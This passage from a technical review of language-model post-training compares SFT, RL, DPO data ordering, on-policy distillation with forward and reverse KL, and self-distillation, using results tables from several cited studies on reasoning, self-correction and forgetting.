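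The best seeds may depend on the model. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Tailored Primitive Initialization is the Secret Key to Reinforcement Learning* that RL seldom finds new patterns of reasoning, because it limits the size of each update and penalises distance from the starting model. In their method, a teacher studies the student's failed attempts and writes demonstrations of how to recover from such failures. They report better results after RL than with a fixed list of habits. SCoRe's first stage similarly prepares the model, but with RL instead of demonstrations.

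### When a better SFT score is a worse start

If SFT is meant to prepare a model for RL, the model's test score after SFT may be a poor guide to the value of that training. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) report in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* that Cen's examples lowered performance after SFT but improved it after RL. They trained hundreds of models with SFT and then GRPO, and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks.

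Several ways of raising the SFT score left the model no better, or worse, after RL. Eight passes through a dataset gave a better score after SFT than two passes, but a clearly worse one after RL. Training on the shortest solutions improved scores quickly, but those models gained much less from RL than models trained on a random selection. For Qwen3-4B, SFT raised accuracy substantially, but accuracy after RL stayed the same or fell.

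Models that scored better after SFT tended to score better after RL, but Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues looked for measures that would predict the final ranking more reliably. The two measures are the loss on held-out demonstrations and pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts at a problem succeeds. The table shows rank correlations with accuracy after RL, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. The researchers could not use held-out loss to compare different datasets, because it also reflects how much the datasets differ.

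| Measured after SFT | Same data, different schedules: Llama-3-8B | Same data, different schedules: Mistral-NeMo-12B | Different data: Llama-3-8B | Different data: Mistral-NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on one attempt | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | – | – |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Pass@64 works better than accuracy because two models with the same accuracy can differ in how much RL can improve them. Suppose one model always solves the same 30 per cent of problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem in 30 per cent of attempts. If $\alpha$ is the success rate on a problem, $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$ is zero on every problem for the first model, so RL has no learning signal. The second model can improve on all of them. Training for many passes or on very uniform examples may push a model towards the first case.

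These results complicate Kopiczko's finding that many repetitions beat new data even as held-out loss rose. The findings can both be true because Kopiczko and colleagues stopped after SFT. Moderate repetition still helped here, and in most experiments two passes through half the data beat one pass through all of it, before and after RL. The study covered only mathematics and did not examine self-correction, but it suggests that a developer who picks the highest-scoring SFT model may discard one that tries more varied approaches.

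### Other models' answers first, the model's own later

The question of order also arises for preference pairs. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed that preference training has two stages, and that a model first needs varied answers, which an existing dataset can supply, and later needs good ones, which it can sample from itself. They ran two rounds of DPO with every combination of off-policy and on-policy pairs, all labelled by the same preference model. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

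| First round | Second round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Off-policy | None | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| On-policy | None | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

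Only Zephyr, which had been through SFT but no preference training, behaves as the two-stage account describes. Training it on off-policy pairs and then on-policy ones gave 33.3 per cent, compared with 22.2 per cent for the reverse order. Llama-3 had already been through Meta's post-training and did best when trained on its own answers throughout. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a sign that it started in the later stage. They place Phi-2 in the early stage, but it hardly improved under any schedule, so its results are weak evidence about order.

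To separate the effect of variety from the effect of who wrote the answers, they also trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3, which were better than the dataset's answers but less varied. In the first round, the Llama-3 pairs raised the win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for the dataset and 5.6 for Zephyr's own answers. In a second round, after a first on the dataset, the gains were 8.6 points for the Llama-3 pairs, 3.0 for the dataset and 12.5 for Zephyr's own answers. Better answers from another model therefore gave about two thirds of the second-round gain that Zephyr's own answers gave.

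Sun and colleagues suggest deciding when to switch by having the preference model compare the model's answers with the dataset's, then training on whichever win more often. This test failed once in the main experiments. After a first round of training on its own answers, Zephyr won most comparisons but still improved more when trained on the dataset's. With another preference loss, SLiC-HF, training on off-policy pairs and then on-policy ones cut Llama-3's win rate to 12.7 per cent, about half its starting level.

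A good training order seems to prepare a model for on-policy data, but not to remove the need for it. A second round of training on fixed pairs raised Zephyr's win rate by 3.0 points, while a round on the model's own answers raised it by 12.5. Those answers were much less useful before training on fixed pairs had improved them. Seeding a habit with demonstrations before RL works similarly, by making the habit common enough for rollouts to show where it helps. Ye's models and the distilled reasoning models learned some corrections from fixed data without an on-policy stage, but their training examples already contained the corrections. None of these studies got a comparable result by reordering examples that lacked corrections.

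## Supervising the model on its own outputs

RL trains a model on its own prefixes, but it usually gives only one reward for a whole answer. *On-policy distillation* also uses the model's own prefixes but gives much more detailed feedback, because a student model writes the rollouts and a teacher model scores every token, much like the expert in DAgger. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models whose developers have used it alongside SFT and RL. Fu, He and colleagues credit two papers that first appeared in 2023: MiniLLM, by Gu and colleagues, and GKD, by Agarwal and colleagues, which extended the method to other measures of disagreement and to mixtures of student and teacher text.

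### Scoring every token

One update works as follows:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. It writes nothing itself.
3. Each token's score is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's.
4. The update makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

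On average, this lowers the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher on the student's own prefixes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_{t} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\bigr)\right]$$

The KL divergence is not symmetric. At a given prefix, its two directions are

$$\text{forward: } \sum_v \pi_{\text{teacher}}(v)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)} \qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(v)}$$

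where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Forward KL is large when the student neglects a token that the teacher considers likely. Reverse KL is large when the student favours a token that the teacher considers unlikely. SFT on a teacher's outputs minimises forward KL on the teacher's prefixes, apart from a constant.

In the 17 × 24 example, suppose after "17 × 20 =" the student gives 320 a probability of 6 per cent and the teacher gives it 0.1 per cent. If the student writes 320, that token gets a score of about −4.1, so the penalty applies directly to the incorrect token.

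The next prefix, "17 × 20 = 320,", never occurs in clean demonstrations. Suppose the teacher would start a correction there with the word "no" 60 per cent of the time and otherwise carry on with "17". *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) derives gradients for the two divergences, which show how strongly an update would raise the student's score for "no".

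| Student's probability of "no" | Push from forward KL | Push from reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 2% | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 0.01% | 0.60 | 0.001 |

If the student already corrects itself fairly often, the choice of divergence hardly matters. But if it almost never does, reverse KL teaches it very little, because reverse KL weights each token's gradient by the student's probability of generating that token.

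Either way, the student learns to correct an error only if the teacher favours the correction. In Lu's example, a student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalised the words that led to the mistake but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from them. Likewise, a teacher that reads "320 + 68 =" may not penalise 388, because it follows from the numbers given. On-policy distillation therefore teaches a student to avoid errors more reliably than to correct them.

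### Accuracy and compute

Lu's experiments at Thinking Machines, published in October 2025, started from Qwen3-8B-Base after SFT on 400,000 prompts. They followed the Qwen team's comparison of on-policy distillation with RL. The table shows both sets of figures.

| Experiment | Training | AIME 2024 | Cost of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Distillation from teacher outputs | 55.0% | not reported |
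| Qwen3 | Followed by RL | 67.6% | 17,920 GPU hours |
| Qwen3 | Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 GPU hours |
| Lu | SFT on 400,000 prompts | 60% | 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations |
| Lu | Followed by SFT up to 2 million prompts | 70% (extrapolated) | 15 × 10²⁰ operations |
| Lu | Followed by on-policy distillation | 70% | 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations |

Lu calculated that on-policy distillation needed about a ninth of the computation of further SFT, or a thirtieth if generating the SFT solutions is included. Both ratios assume an SFT run on 2 million prompts that was never done, and Lu extrapolated its result from the trend up to 400,000. The two methods also used different teachers, with QwQ-32B writing the SFT solutions and Qwen3-8B scoring the rollouts.

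In another test, Lu trained a model with RL and then used the trained model to teach a copy of the original. The student caught up with its teacher in fewer than 10 updates, compared with 70 for RL. This is a fair measure of how quickly a student can copy a strategy, but the 70 RL updates also included finding the strategy.

### Separating the prefixes from the loss

On-policy distillation is a more informative test of exposure bias than RL. Both train the model on its own prefixes instead of the demonstration's, but RL also replaces the target at every token with a single reward, so a difference from SFT could come from either change. Distillation keeps feedback at every token. However, the usual recipe also switches from forward to reverse KL and compares the model's probabilities with the teacher's, whereas SFT imitates one sampled token. An improvement over SFT could therefore come from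 the prefixes, the KL direction or the use of the teacher's probabilities.

Piskorz and colleagues varied the source of the prefixes and the divergence independently, using the teacher's full distribution throughout. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into 1-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. The best average accuracy was 72 per cent with student prefixes and 73 per cent with teacher prefixes. The divergence made more difference, as forward KL gave 71 to 73 per cent in every configuration, while reverse KL ranged from 35 to 72 per cent and was very sensitive to the learning rate.

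Training on student prefixes did help when the problems got harder. When student models trained on three-number Countdown were tested on a four-number version, those trained on their own prefixes did 10 to 15 per cent better, whichever divergence was used.

Student prefixes did clearly better in a similar comparison with a larger model. In *RL Starts before RL*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) distilled a 32-billion-parameter vision-language model into an 8-billion-parameter one and then applied RL. The scores are averages over twenty benchmarks.

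| Prefixes | Divergence | After distillation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's | Reverse KL | 60.7 | 63.0 |
| Student's | Forward KL | 60.2 | 64.9 |
| Teacher's | Reverse KL | 57.1 | 61.9 |
| Teacher's | Forward KL | 56.1 | 59.2 |

Before RL, student prefixes were worth about four points under either divergence, so the change of loss can't explain the benefit here.

Output length may account for some of the disagreement. The teachers' answers in Piskorz's main experiments averaged only 94 to 135 tokens, which leaves little room for errors to accumulate. In a further mathematics test with 622-token answers, student prefixes with reverse KL did best, though there was only one run per condition. Student prefixes therefore seem to help under some conditions, but the benefit may be small for short answers. None of these comparisons included a count of corrections, so they don't show whether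 the students made fewer errors or corrected more of them.

### From 17,000 problems to one

In September 2026, Chinese media reported that researchers at Tsinghua University had cut a training set from 17,000 problems to one and kept most of the benefit. In the paper, by Fu and colleagues, the student was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the teacher was a further-trained model of the same size and family. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

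| Training problems | Before | After 300 updates | After 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 59.1% | 68.5% | 68.4% |
| About 17,000 | 59.1% | 69.8% | 72.1% |

Training on one problem gave 87 per cent of the improvement from the full set after 300 updates and 72 per cent after 1,000. By then, only the full set was still producing gains. Lu had earlier trained a model to nearly match its teacher's performance with a single prompt and 5,120 rollouts.

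The result is less surprising if prefixes are the unit of data. Each update used 64 rollouts, and each rollout visited a different series of prefixes and received a score at every token. Fu and colleagues sorted the prefixes visited in full training into 200 groups by the teacher's internal state. Rollouts on one problem reached 71.5 per cent of the groups within 300 updates. Rollouts on 16 problems from different topics reached 98.9 per cent, and accuracy matched full training.

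A problem that the student never got right worked about as well as an easy one, and even an empty user message worked nearly as well as the real problems, as long as the student started reasoning. The student probably learned a general way of reasoning that the teacher already had, since a single problem cannot teach much new mathematics. One prompt would presumably be no use for teaching a missing fact.

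A fixed dataset lacks prefixes from the current student. When Fu and colleagues reused 64 rollouts from the initial student for every update, accuracy rose for about 200 updates and then stopped improving. The student still learned something from outdated prefixes, just as models did from slightly old pairs in semi-online DPO.

### When the teacher continues from a mistake

A teacher model may provide poor supervision on student outputs that it would never have written. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this *reversed exposure bias* in *Backtracking When It Strays*. The prefixes are now unfamiliar to the teacher instead of the student.

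In tests with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student and much larger teachers, the teachers consistently gave the student's chosen tokens lower probabilities than the student did. As the outputs got longer, the teachers' predictions on the student's text also moved further from their predictions on their own text.

Neither measurement shows that the teacher's guidance was bad. The student's log-probability minus the teacher's, averaged over the student's own samples, is the reverse KL divergence, which is never negative. Even a perfect teacher, if it differs from the student, would therefore assign those samples lower log-probability on average than the student does. Two different solutions also naturally continue with different words. Checking whether the teacher's preferred continuations lead to correct answers would be a better test.

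Wang's remedy, MOTAB, builds a dataset for SFT in four steps:

1. The student writes a solution one step at a time, and the teacher computes how likely it finds each step.
2. If a step falls below a threshold, the student stops. The threshold is lower where the teacher is itself uncertain, since several steps may then be reasonable.
3. The program goes back to the step where the teacher's rating dropped most sharply, and the teacher writes a new continuation from just before it.
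4. The training text joins the student's flawed attempt, a word such as "However", and the teacher's continuation.

In the multiplication example, the result might read "17 × 20 = 320, 17 × 4 = 68. However, 17 × 20 = 340". The teacher writes the correction from a correct prefix, without the mistake in its context, so it can't explain what went wrong.

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of roughly 3 per cent. In their main experiments, MOTAB scored 7.3 points more than the best baseline with one teacher and 2.5 points more with the other. But in a smaller test, MOTAB and ordinary on-policy distillation scored about the same, at 33.8 and 32.9 per cent on AIME 2024 and 79.0 and 79.2 per cent on MATH. Correcting for reversed exposure bias therefore brought no clear gain in accuracy over on-policy distillation, although MOTAB needs less memory and works with teachers that use a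 different vocabulary. Leaving the flawed attempts out of the training texts lowered scores by only about two points. Most of the benefit seems to come from good continuations of the student's own work, and less from seeing errors corrected.

An experiment by Piskorz and colleagues gives better evidence that a teacher can adopt the style of a student's text. They told the teacher to reason in Spanish. Students trained with three of the four combinations of prefix source and divergence switched almost entirely to Spanish, but those trained with reverse KL on their own prefixes mostly kept to English. This is probably because the teacher, when given a partial solution in English, continued in English. Adopting the student's style helps if the teacher's style is unwanted, and it may avoid some of the damage that off-model SFT can do to the student, but it is a drawback if the teacher is supposed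 to interrupt.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, report a failure that could have the same cause. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with a 4-billion-parameter teacher on 904 problems that the student got right at most 75 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations they counted, even as the student moved closer to the teacher. Several configurations steered a frozen student instead of training it, and the main test had only 30 problems. Three repeats of one configuration changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0 points, so the direction of the change is more believable than its size. The same software improved a weaker student's accuracy on easier problems from 43.6 to 48.2 per cent.

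Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to wrong prefixes, but Fu's student improved on a problem it never solved, so wrong prefixes alone cannot cause the failure. The relationship between teacher and student may matter more. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, the first paper in Fu's series, finds that the teacher must reason in a way compatible with the student's and have something new to teach. There are also theoretical reasons for caution. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that, with several teachers, reverse KL can suppress correct answers or favour wrong prefixes in long outputs. The barrier that Rohatgi and colleagues proved for token-wise losses also still applies when the student is too weak to match its teacher.

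### The same model as student and teacher

A developer without a stronger model can use a copy of the student as the teacher by giving the copy extra information. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies *on-policy self-distillation* to reasoning by giving the teacher a worked solution and the student only the problem. The teacher and student then share a style, and the worked solution guides the teacher's predictions.

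Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) make the best case for the method in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42 per cent of examples alone and all of them when it could read a demonstration, which made it a competent teacher when given one. They also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its training. After self-distillation, the model answered 89 per cent of direct questions fully correctly, compared with 80 per cent after SFT. On questions that required using the facts indirectly, it scored 98 per cent after self-distillation and 80 per cent after SFT.

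The control for the teacher's quality, run on the tool-use task, bears most directly on exposure bias. It compared students that learned from the same teacher, a model given demonstrations. Students trained on fixed outputs from the teacher, either by SFT or by matching its probabilities, did worse than students trained on their own outputs.

Self-distillation also preserved a model's reasoning behaviour. When Olmo-3-7B-Think was trained on medical examples that contained no reasoning, SFT shortened its average answer from 4,612 to 3,273 tokens and lowered its accuracy from 31.2 to 23.5 per cent. With self-distillation, its answers averaged 4,180 tokens and its accuracy rose to 43.7 per cent.

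Self-distillation did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, which learned too little from reading demonstrations to teach itself well. It also used about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT, and it was poor at turning a model that does not reason at length into one that does. This last result suggests that self-distillation is less suited to introducing a generation-time behaviour than to keeping an existing one, which it can do better than SFT.

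Qiu and Agarwal found that giving the teacher a worked solution often did not help on competition mathematics. The largest gains came when the teacher used Qwen3's thinking mode and the student did not. After 100 updates in this setup, students whose teachers saw only the problem outscored those whose teachers also saw the solution, by 15.2 points at 4 billion parameters and 8.6 at 8 billion. The students seem to have gained from the teacher's thinking mode, which the model already had.

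When student and teacher both used thinking mode, ordinary self-distillation lowered the students' accuracy by 1.9 to 3.6 points. A variant that gives less weight to whatever the teacher derives from the solution alone raised it by 0.7 to 1.9 points. The teacher initially differs from the student only in seeing the solution, so without it the teacher would have nothing to teach. The solution can therefore help if the method filters its influence.

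One reason for the harm is that a teacher who has read the answer has no need to check anything. Qiu and Agarwal cite work by Kaur and colleagues in which such teachers penalised words that signal reconsideration. Leo Gao described the same problem for demonstrators who know more than the model. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, reports that giving the teacher extra information caused relative drops of up to 17 per cent in thinking models' scores. It attributes the drops to the kind of information rather than to self-distillation itself. Penalising reconsideration would be especially unfortunate when teaching self-correction, since training would remove the checks that the model needs.

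### Staying within SFT

SFT on the model's own correct answers is already close to RL. If the reward $r$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the simplest RL update follows

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\bigl[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

When RL gives right answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0, the wrong answers contribute nothing to the policy gradient, which becomes the SFT gradient on the right answers. RL and SFT on the model's own right answers differ when the developer keeps training on old samples, or when the RL method also lowers the probability of wrong answers, as GRPO does.

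Filtering a model's outputs cannot add solutions that the model never writes. One of Wang and colleagues' baselines was rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which usually means SFT on a model's own correct answers. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student, it reached 5.8 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 18.8 per cent for SFT on a teacher's solutions.

Training on unfiltered samples has had mixed results. The blog post *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* describes work by Zhang and colleagues in which a model got better at coding after SFT on one unchecked answer of its own per prompt. But Lu trained Qwen3-32B on its own samples and found that it followed instructions less well at any practical learning rate. Lu's explanation is that each batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so the first updates change the model, and it then trains on samples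 from its earlier version.

*Towards On-Policy SFT*, presented at ICML 2026, offers two ways to bring ordinary demonstrations closer to the model. *In-distribution fine-tuning* changes the loss using a measure of how well the data fit the model's own distribution. *Hinted decoding* changes the data by realigning the training texts with what the model would write. Together they generalised about as well as DPO and SimPO, but those are offline methods, so the result does not show that SFT can match training on fresh rollouts. Text in the model's style may also lack the mistakes the model would make.

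### Does on-policy training reduce forgetting?

Training a model on a new task often damages its older abilities. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld and colleagues argued that on-policy training does less damage because it keeps the model close to where it started. Many policies can solve a given task. A model that learns from its own successful samples moves towards the nearest of these policies, as measured by KL divergence, while an SFT dataset may pull it towards a distant one.

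Several experiments fit this account. When Shenfeld and colleagues taught a model three skills in turn, it kept the earlier skills with self-distillation but lost them with SFT. Lu fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat, which lowered its IFEval score from 85 to 79 per cent. On-policy distillation from the original Qwen3-8B brought the score back up to 83 per cent without erasing what the model had learned from the documents.

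In a code-editing test reported in the blog post on distributions, a student forgot less than its teacher. The teacher, trained by SFT, scored 28.6 per cent on LiveCodeBench, and the student, distilled from it on-policy, scored 29.7 per cent. The student also made far fewer unnecessary edits. The difference on LiveCodeBench is small, but a student that only copied the teacher should not have improved on either measure.

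Piskorz and colleagues challenge this explanation. In a controlled comparison, performance on older abilities fell by at most 1.3 points at a low learning rate and by 11.2 to 14.0 points at five times that rate. It made little difference whether the student trained on its own prefixes or the teacher's, and at matched learning rates on Countdown, teacher prefixes usually caused slightly less forgetting. With forward KL, accuracy on the new task was almost as high at the lower rate.

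This affects the earlier comparisons because Shenfeld and colleagues chose each method's settings by its accuracy on the new task, which may have favoured needlessly aggressive SFT. But when they plotted new skills against old ones across many trained models, self-distillation still offered the better trade-off, so the learning rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Piskorz's teacher-prefix runs were also gentler than ordinary SFT, since they matched full distributions from a teacher in the same model family. Developers who see forgetting after SFT should at least try a lower learning rate before generating rollouts.

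### What reinforcement learning adds and costs

On-policy distillation trains a student to match its teacher, while RL needs only a way of judging results and can reward a correction that no available teacher would make. But RL's feedback is much sparser, because a wrong final answer lowers the probability of the whole rollout without showing which step was at fault. When Fu and colleagues trained models with each method on the same single problem, distillation improved accuracy more than twice as much as RL over 1,000 updates. The RL model soon solved the problem in nearly every rollout, which left almost no differences in reward to learn from.

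On-policy distillation can also be used before RL. In Dong's text experiments, it raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score only from 36.5 to 37.0. After the same RL, though, the distilled model reached 59.2, compared with 51.9 for RL alone and 47.5 for SFT followed by RL. In the vision-language experiments, forward KL led to better results after RL, although reverse KL had scored higher before it. Dong and colleagues suggest that good preparation preserves alternatives for RL to select from. Piskorz and colleagues found no such lasting benefit from student prefixes, as their strongest models after RL had trained on teacher prefixes.

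RL provides no signal for a behaviour that the model never samples, so developers often train the model on demonstrations of such behaviours first. Suppose the student makes a mistake in 6 per cent of its rollouts on 17 × 24 and starts a correction after 1 in 10,000 of those mistakes. RL would then have one correction to reinforce in about 167,000 rollouts. Distillation with forward KL and the teacher's full distribution needs only the mistake, which occurs about once in 17 rollouts, and a teacher that would correct it.
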